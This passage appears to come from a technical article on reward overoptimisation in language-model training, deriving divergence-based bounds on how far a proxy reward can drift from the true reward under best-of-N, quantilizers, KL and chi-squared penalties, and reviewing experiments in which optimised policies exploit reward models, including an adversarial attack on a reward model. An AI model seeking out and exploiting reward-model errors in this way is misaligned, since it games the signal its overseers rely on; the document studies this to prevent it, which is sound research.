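Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for tails that are heavy but still fall faster than any power of t. They assume that the reward, measured from its reference average, exceeds t in size with probability at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ), so that θ = 2 is the sub-Gaussian case and a θ below 1 permits heavy tails. For any order α above 1, the gain in reward is then at most

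K · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends only on α and θ. The proof works equally well with the error in place of the reward. At order 2 and θ = 1/2 the bound grows with the square of log C, which is far slower than √C once C is very large. It is a poor choice for small changes, because it stays above 2K even if the policy has not moved.

### A rare response with a large error

For example, suppose the reference policy produces a certain response with probability 10⁻⁹, and the proxy overrates it by 1,000. The proxy scores every other response correctly, and this response's true reward is average. The reward error ε is then only 0.032. Optimisation raises the response's probability to 0.01 and scales down the probabilities of the others.

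The proxy–true gap is now 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the true reward has not changed.

| Measure of movement | Value | Matching description of the error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.15 nats | Smallest valid σ, 155 | 85 |
| C | 100,000 | Root-mean-square error, 0.032 | 10 |
| C_max | 10,000,000 | Mean absolute error, 0.000001 | 10 |

A designer who used the standard deviation of 0.032 in place of σ would calculate a KL bound of 0.017, nearly 600 times too small.

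The KL divergence of 0.15 nats would normally be considered small. By Mroueh's formulas, choosing the better of two samples gives a KL divergence of up to 0.19 nats and a C of at most 1.33. The two changes have similar KL divergences, although their values of C differ by a factor of about 75,000.

For the same reason, a KL penalty does little to discourage the change. The change adds 10 to the proxy reward and incurs a penalty of 0.15β, so it raises the penalised reward unless β exceeds 66. A β that high would almost stop useful optimisation. If a proxy's scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy would raise the mean score by only 0.015. A chi-squared penalty outweighs the reward from the same change at any β above 0.0001.

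### When KL is enough

The example relies on an error of 1,000. If the true reward and the proxy both lie between 0 and 10, the error lies between −10 and 10, and a policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats can increase the average error by at most 5.5. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest using a bounded or light-tailed reward to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. Clipping the proxy has a drawback if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Their example is a trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its designer clipped the profits it learns from.

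Light tails limit the gap, but they do not ensure that the true reward improves. Kwa and colleagues prove that it does improve if the error is also independent of the true reward. A KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(r̂/β), which equals exp(r*/β)·exp(e/β). Under independence, the second factor does not affect the distribution of true rewards, so the policy does as well as if it had optimised the true reward directly. If the true reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β falls to zero.

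Independence between the error and the true reward is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In their example, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of true reward. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As the acceptance threshold rises, the average true reward of accepted responses tends to 1 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0), and in either case stronger selection stops helping. They also use this kind of dependence to explain overoptimisation in experiments with apparently light-tailed reward models.

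### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. The Hill estimator, which measures how slowly a tail falls, should settle at a steady value if the tail is heavy, but it did not. The smaller model's scores on random sequences of tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores on 30,000 random sequences had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail.

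Sampling reveals little about events as rare as one in a billion, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its probability under the Llama model was around e^(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in proxy reward. KL limits the gain from this string because the string is very improbable and its score is not very high. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find worse cases.

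In more recent work, Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for. To study heavy tails, they therefore had to create them by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on these scores and judged it with a stronger reward model in place of the true reward. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

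In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family with token sequences that need not form meaningful text. With a KL penalty, the scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's scores eventually fell as the target model's scores rose. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced both effects. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary responses and still give extreme scores to responses that an optimiser finds.

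These experiments are weaker evidence for the higher orders than they appear. Zhang and colleagues used the same β at every order in both experiments, and D_α never decreases as α rises, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger. A KL penalty with a larger β might have prevented some of the collapse. Each experiment also used another reward model as the judge, and that model has its own errors.

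Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate how heavy the tail of the reward scores is for each prompt and use this to set a penalty between KL and chi-squared. By a heavy tail they mean that many responses score close to the maximum of a bounded scale. Their estimates therefore can't be used to determine whether a proxy has the unbounded, heavy-tailed errors involved in catastrophic Goodhart.

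All these measurements concern the tail of the proxy's scores. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed errors could produce such scores only if heavy tails in the true reward cancelled them out. This is reasonable for ordinary responses, but it does not establish how large the errors are on the responses an optimiser might find. To measure those errors, someone would have to judge the responses by the true reward.

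### Matching the divergence to the error

A designer without good evidence about the tails of the reward error should default to the chi-squared bound, because it requires only a finite variance. In the table, the KL and chi-squared bounds limit how much the average error can rise above its value under the reference policy, and the other two limit the average size of the error.

| Divergence | Assumption about the error | Bound | When to use it |
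|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Lies in an interval of width b | b · √(KL/2) | The true reward and the proxy both have known, narrow limits. |
| KL | Sub-Gaussian with parameter σ | σ · √(2·KL) | There are grounds beyond a sample for trusting σ, even on very rare responses. |
| KL | Sub-gamma with parameters σ and c | σ · √(2·KL) + c·KL | Large errors become rare only exponentially fast, and σ and c are known. |
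| Chi-squared | Finite variance | √(chi-squared) · sd_ref(e) | The designer knows the typical size of the errors but not the shape of their tail. |
| Rényi of order α above 1 | Finite moment of order m = α/(α − 1) | exp((α − 1)·D_α/α) times the m-th root of that moment | The variance is infinite or dominated by a few errors (α above 2), or higher moments are known to be small (α below 2). |
| Maximum ratio | Finite mean absolute error | C_max times the mean absolute error | The method limits w directly, as a quantilizer does, or only the average harm is known. |

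## Calculating how the coefficient grows with optimisation

A designer needs a value for the divergence to use the bound √C · ε or a related bound. For the common ways of optimising a proxy, the designer can calculate C and KL from the density ratio w, which depends on a setting they control, such as N or β. The formulas below are for a single prompt.

### Best-of-N

Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of reference responses that score below it. If no two responses tie, the ranks of reference responses are uniform on that interval. The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N draws do, which happens with probability u^N. The density of its rank is the derivative of u^N, and because the reference density is 1, this is also the density ratio:

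w = N·u^(N−1).

C is the average of w² under the reference policy, and KL is the average of log w under best-of-N:

C = ∫₀¹ N²·u^(2N−2) du = N²/(2N − 1)

KL = log N + (N − 1)·E_π[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N for the chosen response. Mroueh derives both results and uses the same method to show that the Rényi divergence of order α is log(N^α/(α(N − 1) + 1))/(α − 1). The maximum ratio is N.

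| N | KL (nats) | C | √C, the multiplier of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 128 | 11.3 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 512 | 22.6 |

C is about N/2 because the ratio w for the chosen response is spread almost evenly between 0 and N. Once N is large, doubling N doubles C but adds only about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence.

### Ties and repeated responses

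Earlier work, including that of Stiennon and colleagues, treated the KL formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one with probability 2^(−N), so C never exceeds 2 and KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

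The formulas fail here because the same response can appear more than once among the N draws. A response with a substantial probability occupies an interval of ranks, and its density ratio is the average of N·u^(N−1) over that interval. Averaging over intervals can only lower the mean square, so C falls below N²/(2N − 1). Mroueh proves the equivalent result for a family of divergences. A designer can therefore always use the no-ties formulas in a bound, though the bound may be looser than necessary.

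Ties between different responses have a similar effect. Suppose a grader tests programs and marks each one pass or fail, and 20% of the reference policy's programs pass. If best-of-16 picks at random among the programs that pass, C is 4.7 instead of 8.3. C never exceeds 5, however large N becomes, because at most the policy chooses a random passing program every time. If the designer breaks ties by a second criterion, such as length, this limit no longer applies and C can again approach N²/(2N − 1).

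For long free-form answers, the correction is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a reference probability above δ, the formula overstates KL by at most 2N(N − 1)δ nats. With N = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. But when they gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was loose even at N of about 20.

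For such prompts, the designer can get a better figure from the reference probability p of each returned response. Best-of-N cannot return a response that is not among the N draws, so

w ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p.

Averaging the right-hand side over returned responses gives an upper bound on C, and averaging its logarithm gives one of the upper bounds on KL that Beirami and colleagues prove. If p is very small, the right-hand side is close to N, which is about twice the true C, so the no-ties formula is the better choice.

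Repeated responses can also make C grow in jumps. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with five responses, in which the best has probability 0.0001 and the others share the rest equally. At N = 100, best-of-N nearly always returns the second-best response, KL is 1.41 nats and C is 4.9. At N = 1,000, it returns the best response about 10% of the time, and C rises to 94 while KL rises only to 1.82 nats.

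### Keeping the top fraction

A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q has w = 1/q on everything it can return, so C is 1/q and the KL divergence is log(1/q). Keeping the top 1% gives C = 100 and a KL of 4.6 nats.

A designer can build this policy by setting a threshold on the proxy and drawing responses until one reaches it. Beirami and colleagues call this method rewind-and-repeat. It needs 1/q draws on average, which equals C, so the average number of draws estimates C directly. The method reaches a C of 128 with 128 draws on average, whereas best-of-256 always makes 256 draws to reach the same C.

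The designer should set the threshold separately for each prompt. Suppose the designer instead uses one threshold for all prompts, and that one reference response in ten reaches it on 99% of prompts, but only one in a million does on the rest. The average KL is 2.4 nats, the same as keeping the top 9% of responses on every prompt. The average C is about 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of prompts on which responses rarely reach the threshold.

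Keeping the top fraction gives the smallest C possible for a given KL. *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) states the general rule that a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. KL is the Rényi divergence of order 1 and log C is that of order 2, so C is always at least exp(KL). The two are equal only if w is the same for every response the policy can return. For best-of-N, C is about 1.36 times exp(KL) when N is large. C has no upper limit for a given KL.

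### Training with a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, the best policy has w = exp(r̂/β)/Z, as in the derivation of DPO, so a response that scores β higher than another has a w that is e (about 2.7) times as large. No response loses all its probability, however low its score.

The values of C and KL depend on how the proxy scores of reference responses are distributed. Suppose they are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. Then Z = exp(s²/(2β²)), and the optimised policy's scores are also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean of s²/β. This gives

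KL = E_π[r̂]/β − log Z = s²/β² − s²/(2β²) = s²/(2β²)

C = E_ref[exp(2r̂/β)]/Z² = exp(2s²/β²)/exp(s²/β²) = exp(s²/β²).

C is therefore exp(2·KL), the square of the smallest value possible for that KL. Halving β doubles the gain in proxy reward and quadruples KL, but raises C to the fourth power. With s = 1, C is 2.7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5 and 8.9 million at β = 0.25.

These formulas describe the exact optimum, which a training run may not reach. The designer can instead sample responses from the trained policy and average w, since a language model gives the probability of any response. Sampling estimates KL well but C badly. In the normal case with a KL divergence of 4.55 nats, C is about 8,900, but the median w is 95. Half of C comes from about one in 800 of the optimised policy's responses, and a sample of 100 will probably contain none of them. The estimate will usually be far too low,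 with no sign of the error in the sample.

### Training with a chi-squared penalty

Under a chi-squared penalty, as shown earlier, the best policy has w = max(0, (r̂ − λ)/(2β)). Raising the score by β adds one half to w instead of multiplying it by e, and responses that score below λ get zero probability.

The exponential and linear forms of w both follow from the same optimality condition. If the penalty is β·E_ref[f(w)] for a suitable convex function f, raising w for a response increases the penalty at a rate of β·f′(w) per unit of reference probability. At the optimum, this rate equals the score minus a constant for every response that keeps some probability. For KL, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, so w is exponential in the score. For chi-squared, f′(w) = 2(w − 1), so w is linear in the score. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the solution for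 any such f and shows when it sets w to zero for some responses. A penalty can remove a response completely only if f′ is finite at w = 0. The logarithm is not finite there, so a KL penalty always leaves every response with some probability.

If the chi-squared penalty removes no responses, then w − 1 = (r̂ − E_ref[r̂])/2β and

C = 1 + s²/(4β²),

where s is the standard deviation of the proxy scores. This holds for any distribution of scores, normal or not. C grows with the inverse square of β, compared with the exponential of the inverse square for a KL penalty and normal scores.

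KL is about half of chi-squared for small changes in policy, so a KL penalty with weight β has nearly the same effect as a chi-squared penalty with weight β/2. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) explains that chi-squared is a quadratic approximation to every divergence of this type near w = 1, so the choice of penalty matters mainly for large changes. The table below compares matched pairs of penalties for normal scores with s = 1, allowing for the responses that the chi-squared penalty removes.

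| β for KL penalty | Gain in proxy reward | C | β for chi-squared penalty | Gain in proxy reward | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 55 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 8,900,000 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The chi-squared penalty also gains less proxy reward in each row, so part of the difference in C comes from weaker optimisation. At equal gain the difference is smaller but still large. Raising the average score by 2.83 standard deviations, as best-of-256 does, requires a C of about 3,000 with a KL penalty and about 125 with a chi-squared penalty.

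### Limits on the density ratio

If proxy rewards lie between 0 and R, each penalty also limits the maximum ratio. The average of w under the reference policy is 1, so at least one response has w ≤ 1. No other response can score more than R above it. Under the chi-squared penalty w rises by at most 1/(2β) per point of score, which gives

C_max ≤ 1 + R/(2β).

Under the KL penalty, log w rises with the score by 1/β per point, so the same argument gives only C_max ≤ exp(R/β).

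Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove a limit of 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, for a penalty that adds KL to their half-sized chi-squared divergence. Under their solution, the ratio w satisfies w + log w = (r̂ − λ)/β. For high-scoring responses, w dominates the left side, so the ratio grows almost linearly with the score. For low-scoring responses, log w dominates, so the ratio shrinks exponentially as the score falls but never reaches zero. The chi-squared part therefore limits large ratios, while the KL part only keeps probabilities positive, which their training method requires.

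For example, suppose R = 10 and β = 1, so that the limits are 6 for the chi-squared penalty and about 22,000 for the KL penalty. Suppose also that one reference response in a million scores 10 and the rest score 0. Training with the KL penalty raises the share of high-scoring responses to 2.2%, and C is 465. Training with the chi-squared penalty raises that share to only six in a million, and C stays very close to 1. The designer would have to cut the chi-squared β to about 0.0002 to reach 2.2%.

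C_max can be very large even when C is small. If the high-scoring response had a probability of one in a billion, optimisation with the KL penalty would still multiply that probability by about 22,000, but C would be only 1.5. Huang, Block and colleagues make the same point about policies of this exponential form, and treat a guarantee that depends on C_max as much weaker than one that depends on C.

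### The same KL with a different C

The next table lists the formulas and compares the methods at a KL divergence of 4.55 nats, the value for best-of-256. The formulas for the two penalties assume that the reference policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s.

| Method | Density ratio w | KL | C | C at 4.55 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fraction q | 1/q if kept, otherwise 0 | log(1/q) | 1/q | 95 |
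| Chi-squared penalty | max(0, (r̂ − λ)/2β) | No simple formula | 1 + s²/(4β²) if few responses are cut | About 120 |
| Best-of-N | N·u^(N−1) | log N − (N − 1)/N | N²/(2N − 1) | 128 |
| KL penalty | exp(r̂/β)/Z | s²/(2β²) | exp(s²/β²) | About 8,900 |

The KL penalty's C is 70 times that of best-of-256, so its basic bound is about eight times as large for the same ε. With normally distributed scores, the KL penalty raises proxy reward by 3.0 standard deviations, only modestly more than best-of-256 and the chi-squared penalty (2.8 each) or the top fraction (2.6). These policies would look much alike on a plot of reward or win rate against KL, which researchers commonly use to compare methods.

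The large value of C depends on the far upper tail of the scores. The KL-penalised policy's average score is 3 standard deviations above the reference average, but the responses that contribute most to C score around 6 standard deviations above it. The reference policy produces a response with a score that high about once in a billion draws. An ordinary sample is too small to show whether the scores are still normal that far into the tail, so the figure of 8,900 applies to an idealised model. If the tail ends sooner, C could be much smaller.

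How much C grows under a KL penalty depends on the upper tail of the proxy's scores. Suppose the designer replaces each score with its rank u among reference responses, which Beirami and colleagues call calibration, and then trains with a KL penalty. The ratio w is then proportional to exp(u/β), where u is at most 1. For small β, C is about 1/(2β) and KL is about log(1/β) − 1. With β = 1/256, C is 128 and KL is 4.55 nats, the same as for best-of-256. The KL penalty therefore does not always produce a large C, but it does when it multiplies probabilities by an exponential function of a score with a long upper tail.

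A designer who knows only the KL divergence of a trained policy can therefore calculate a lower limit on C, exp(KL), but no upper limit. Converting that KL into an equivalent N and using N/2 as the coefficient could understate C by a large factor. The formula for the method actually used, or a limit on w enforced during training, is a safer basis for estimating C.

### The effect of response length

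A language model writes a response one token at a time, and the density ratio of the whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the tokens are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages, so the response's C is the product of its tokens' C values. KL averages the logarithm of the product, so the response's KL is the sum of its tokens' KL values. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) lists this additive property for independent distributions in general.

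A small change at each token can therefore produce a large C. If C is 1.05 for each token, then C for a 200-token response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If the change at each token is spread over many possible tokens, the KL divergence is about 0.025 nats per token, or about 5 nats in total. For a 2,000-token response, the KL divergence would be about 50 nats and C would have more than 40 digits.

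Each token in real text depends on the tokens before it. The total KL is still the sum of the average KL at each position, but C is no longer exactly the product of the per-token coefficients. If the coefficient for the next token is at most c after every possible beginning, then C for a response of T tokens is at most c^T. For this bound to guarantee that C stays below 10, c can be at most about 1.012 for 200 tokens and 1.0012 for 2,000.

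Length does not always raise C. Best-of-16 has a C of at most 8.3 whether responses have 20 tokens or 2,000, because it only selects among complete responses. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a blockwise variant, which draws N candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the best and continues from there, so its limit on C grows with the number of blocks. With four candidates per block, each block multiplies the limit by 16/7. After ten blocks the limit is about 3,900, although KL is at most 6.4 nats. Selecting once among complete responses would reach that KL at N of about 1,600, with a C of about 800.

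## Turning the bound into a guarantee for the optimised policy

A small proxy–true gap means that the proxy accurately estimates the optimised policy's true reward, but not that the policy is good, because a policy that barely moves from the reference also has a small gap. The designer also needs a bound on regret relative to a comparator, which can be any policy they would have liked to obtain. One such comparator picks at random from the best sixteenth of the reference policy's responses, ranked by true reward, and has a concentrability coefficient of 16.

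### Optimising without a penalty

Let π be the policy with the highest average proxy reward among the candidates, and π* a comparator that is also a candidate. Write C and C* for their coefficients. The regret is the sum of three differences:

E_π*[r*] − E_π[r*] = (E_π*[r*] − E_π*[r̂]) + (E_π*[r̂] − E_π[r̂]) + (E_π[r̂] − E_π[r*]).

The first difference is the amount by which the proxy underrates the comparator, and the basic bound limits it to √C*·ε. The second is zero or negative because π has the highest proxy reward. The third is the proxy–true gap of the learned policy, which is at most √C·ε. Therefore

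regret ≤ (√C* + √C) · ε.

The designer controls C* by choosing the comparator, but nothing in the training method limits C. For example, a policy that always returns the same response has C = 1/p, where p is that response's probability under the reference policy.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reference policy produces three kinds of response. The proxy is wrong only about the flawed responses, so ε² is 1/400 and ε is 0.05.

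| Response | Share under π_ref | Proxy reward | True reward | Share without a penalty | Share with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 1/400 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 5.8% |
| Good | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 94.2% |
| Ordinary | The rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the optimiser returns only flawed responses. Its true reward is 0, and its regret is 0.9 relative to a comparator that returns only good ones. If it always returns the same flawed response, and the reference policy gives that response probability 1/10,000, then C is 10,000. The bound on regret is then (4 + 100) × 0.05, or about 5, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

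Before training, the designer does not know which policy the optimiser will choose, so a guarantee has to replace C with the largest coefficient among all candidates. This is called all-policy coverage. If the candidates include every possible policy, the largest coefficient is the reciprocal of the rarest response's probability, which is extremely large for a language model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues treat dependence on all-policy coverage as typical of methods without pessimism, including DPO. A guarantee under single-policy coverage would depend only on C*, but obtaining one requires changing the objective.

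### Why a penalty gives single-policy coverage

By the basic bound, any policy's true reward is at least E_π[r̂] − √C·ε. A cautious designer could maximise this lower limit instead of the proxy. A penalty proportional to C has nearly the same effect, because for any positive β

√C · ε ≤ β·C + ε²/(4β).

The right-hand side minus the left is the square of √(β·C) − ε/(2√β), so it is never negative.

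Now let π maximise E_π[r̂] − β·C. This is the same as maximising with a penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence, since the two penalties differ by a constant. Its true reward satisfies

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β·C − ε²/(4β)

≥ E_π*[r̂] − β·C* − ε²/(4β)

≥ E_π*[r*] − √C*·ε − β·C* − ε²/(4β).

The first line combines the lower limit with the inequality above. The second holds because π scores at least as well as π* on the penalised proxy. The third applies the basic bound to the comparator. Rearranging gives

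regret ≤ √C*·ε + β·C* + ε²/(4β).

The learned policy's coefficient no longer appears in the bound. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when β = ε/(2√C*), where each term equals √C*·ε/2, so the regret is at most 2√C*·ε.

This is pessimism because the objective lowers each policy's estimated reward by a penalty that grows with the estimate's possible error. Optimisation can still favour a response that is rare under the reference policy, but only if its proxy reward outweighs the penalty. The method does not require knowing which responses the proxy overrates. A KL penalty does not provide the same protection, because C has no upper limit for a given KL.

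With ε = 0.05 and C* = 16, the best β is 0.00625 and the regret is at most 0.4. In the table, the policy trained with this penalty still produces some flawed responses, but its true reward is 0.85 and its regret is only 0.05.

### Setting the penalty

The best β depends on C*, which the designer may not know. If β is half or twice the best value, the limit on regret rises only from 2√C*·ε to 2.25√C*·ε. A designer with no idea of C* can set β = ε/2. The limit then grows in proportion to C* rather than √C*, and in the example it is 0.625. Huang, Zhan and colleagues suggest a similar default, with β proportional to the estimated reward error. They also show that, if the policies come from a class of reward models, some value of β achieves the √C* rate against every comparator at once, but they say it is unclear how to find that value from data.

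A single run with a fixed β has a guarantee against every comparator. With β = 0.00625, the regret is at most 0.225 relative to a comparator with C* = 4, but the bound for C* = 100 is above 1 and therefore vacuous. The centred version of the argument shows that training can lower the policy's true reward below that of the reference policy, where it started, by at most ε²/(4β), which is 0.1 here.

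### What no method can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that the dependence on √C*·ε is unavoidable. For any reference policy, any method and any C* from 16 up to the largest coefficient possible, there is a true reward, a proxy with error ε and a comparator with a coefficient of at most C* for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √C* · ε.

In the example this is 0.05, against a guarantee of 0.4.

A simple case shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose the reference policy's responses fall into 16 equally likely groups and the proxy gives every response a score of zero. The true reward is 0.2 for responses in one group, the good group, and zero for the rest, so ε is √(0.2²/16) = 0.05. The designer sees the same proxy whichever group is good. Any method produces a policy that gives at least one group a probability of 1/16 or less, and if that group is the good one, the policy's true reward is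 at most 0.2/16 = 0.0125. A policy that returns only responses from the good group has C* = 16 and a true reward of 0.2, so the regret is at least 0.1875. This is close to √C*·ε = 0.2 and higher than the general result, which also covers reference policies whose responses do not divide so evenly.

The regret here comes from good responses that the proxy underrates. No flawed response has a high score, so preventing overoptimisation would not help. Drawing more samples from the reference policy or using a stronger optimiser would not help either, because neither reveals which group is good.

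A designer can still do better than this limit by collecting new labels or using knowledge about the errors beyond their root-mean-square size. A method can also have far less regret on a particular proxy than in the worst case, as the penalised policy does in the table.

### How many comparisons a small error requires

The guarantee takes ε as given. For preference data, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove a bound on ε that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled comparisons, and grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. For a fixed set of candidates, the bound on regret under single-policy coverage is therefore proportional to √(C*/n). Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons, as does keeping it the same for a comparator with four times the coefficient.

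Relying on all-policy coverage can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. With C* = 16 and a worst coefficient of 10,000, the unpenalised guarantee is 104ε and the penalised one is 8ε. To match the penalised guarantee, the unpenalised method needs an error 13 times smaller, which by the same scaling requires about 170 times as many comparisons.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the reward range and soon becomes impractical. Suppose the designer wants to estimate the reward difference between two responses with a standard error of 0.1. By the usual formula for this model, labellers must compare the two about 500 times if the true difference is 1, about 15,000 times if it is 5 and about 2.2 million times if it is 10. Rescaling the reward does not avoid this, because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes the unit.

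The number of comparisons in this calculation grows roughly as e^R for a difference of R. The regret guarantee of Huang, Zhan and colleagues contains a factor of e^(2R_max), where R_max is the range of the true reward, so the number of comparisons it requires grows as e^(4R_max). Part of that growth probably comes from the proof's worst-case analysis. If most pairs of reference responses differ only slightly in quality, their labels are more informative than in the worst case.

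### Greedy and pessimistic learning from preferences

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the two approaches when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Both first fit the weights to the preference data in the usual way. The greedy policy then returns the response with the highest estimated reward. The pessimistic method scores each policy by its lowest average reward under any set of weights close enough to the fitted one, and picks the policy with the highest score.

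Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four responses, the greedy policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. On the same problem, the pessimistic method's regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a constant. Greedy learning can fail this way when some response hardly ever appears in the comparisons. The estimated reward for that response is then close to arbitrary, and the greedy policy chooses it whenever the estimate is the highest. They connect the result to overoptimisation in experiments, but a theorem about one constructed problem does not show how often real reward models fail like this.

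The coefficient in their guarantee measures coverage of features rather than responses. A response absent from the data can still be well covered if its features resemble combinations of those in the data, so this coefficient suits language models better than a ratio of probabilities for whole responses. They subtract a baseline from the features because comparisons provide information only about differences, which is much the same reason that the centred bound subtracts the average error. In their two-response example, the coefficient can be arbitrarily large without a baseline but is at most 1 with a suitable one. They also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic guarantee by more than a constant factor.

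Their method is hard to apply to a neural network because the designer cannot easily list all the reward functions consistent with the data. As a substitute, Zhu and colleagues suggest penalties that keep the policy close to the original model, and say that their analysis provides a rationale for them. That rationale is stronger for a chi-squared penalty than for the commonly used KL penalty, since only the chi-squared penalty limits √C·ε. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a modified form of DPO to extend the single-policy guarantee to general classes of language models.

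### Numerical ratings or pairs

With numerical ratings, a designer can train the reward model to predict either each rating or the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. Experiments have not settled which works better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in theory, assuming that the true reward is the sum of a part the model can learn and an arbitrary part that depends only on the prompt.

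For example, raters may mark down every answer to an irritating question. A model trained on individual ratings may fit this prompt-only part using features of the answers. If the model cannot represent this part, the error bound for individual ratings contains a term that does not shrink with more data. Training on differences cancels the prompt-only part and removes the term. Lee and colleagues measure the centred error, which is the square of sd_ref(e) averaged over prompts, so their results can be used directly in the centred bound.

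These results are for a finite set of candidate reward functions. For rewards that are linear in known features, neither method is always better. Training on differences still removes the bias, but its estimates can be noisier when responses to the same prompt have similar features. Differences are therefore preferable if ratings vary between prompts in ways the model cannot capture, and individual ratings may be better if that variation is small. Both bounds grow only polynomially with the reward range. The exponential dependence on that range comes from recording which response won without recording by how much.

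### Faster rates for a different target

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves rates that seem better than those above. It studies learning from noisy numerical rewards for the reference policy's responses. With a KL penalty and pessimistic estimates, the loss shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n under single-policy coverage. With a chi-squared penalty, the method needs neither pessimistic estimates nor any coverage condition. In simulations, the loss fell at about the predicted rate, and coverage affected it under the KL penalty but hardly at all under the chi-squared penalty.

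The loss in these results is the shortfall in the penalised objective, E_π[r*] − β·KL or its chi-squared equivalent, relative to the policy that maximises it, rather than regret in true reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a response with true reward 1 in 1% of cases and a response with reward 0 otherwise. With β = 1, the best penalised policy raises the share of good responses only to 2.7% under a KL penalty and 1.5% under a chi-squared penalty. A method that finds this policy exactly has no loss by the measure of Zhao and colleagues, but its regret is more than 0.97 relative to a policy that always gives the good response.

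The faster rate comes from the curvature of the penalty. Near the maximum of a curved objective, a small mistake in the policy costs an amount proportional to its square. For the chi-squared penalty, an argument like theirs limits the shortfall to ε²/(4β), which is proportional to 1/n for a fixed β. The comparator's penalised reward cannot exceed the maximum, so if chi-squared* is its divergence,

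regret ≤ β · chi-squared* + ε²/(4β).

More data reduces the second term but not the first. To make the regret small, the designer has to lower β as the data accumulate. The best choice is β = ε/(2√chi-squared*), which gives a regret of at most √chi-squared* · ε. This bound shrinks only as 1/√n.

The curvature improves the constant. With ε = 0.05 and C* = 16, the limit is √15 × 0.05 = 0.194, about half the earlier guarantee of 0.4 and only slightly above the 0.1875 that no method could beat in the example with 16 groups. This version requires the optimiser to find the exact maximum over all policies, whereas the earlier proof also holds for a restricted class of policies because it requires only that the learned policy do at least as well as the comparator on the penalised proxy.

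Zhao and colleagues note that the number of samples needed to maximise unpenalised reward grows at least as the inverse square of the permitted regret. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a KL penalty and finite sets of prompts and responses, the loss shrinks as 1/n while β is well above √(S·A·C_max/n). Here S and A are the numbers of prompts and responses, and C_max is the maximum ratio of the best penalised policy. Below that level the loss shrinks as 1/√n, even though it still includes the penalty. The paper's lower bounds match both rates up to logarithmic factors. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the faster rate to a KL penalty with the two policies swapped, again for the penalised objective.

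## Training a language model with a chi-squared penalty

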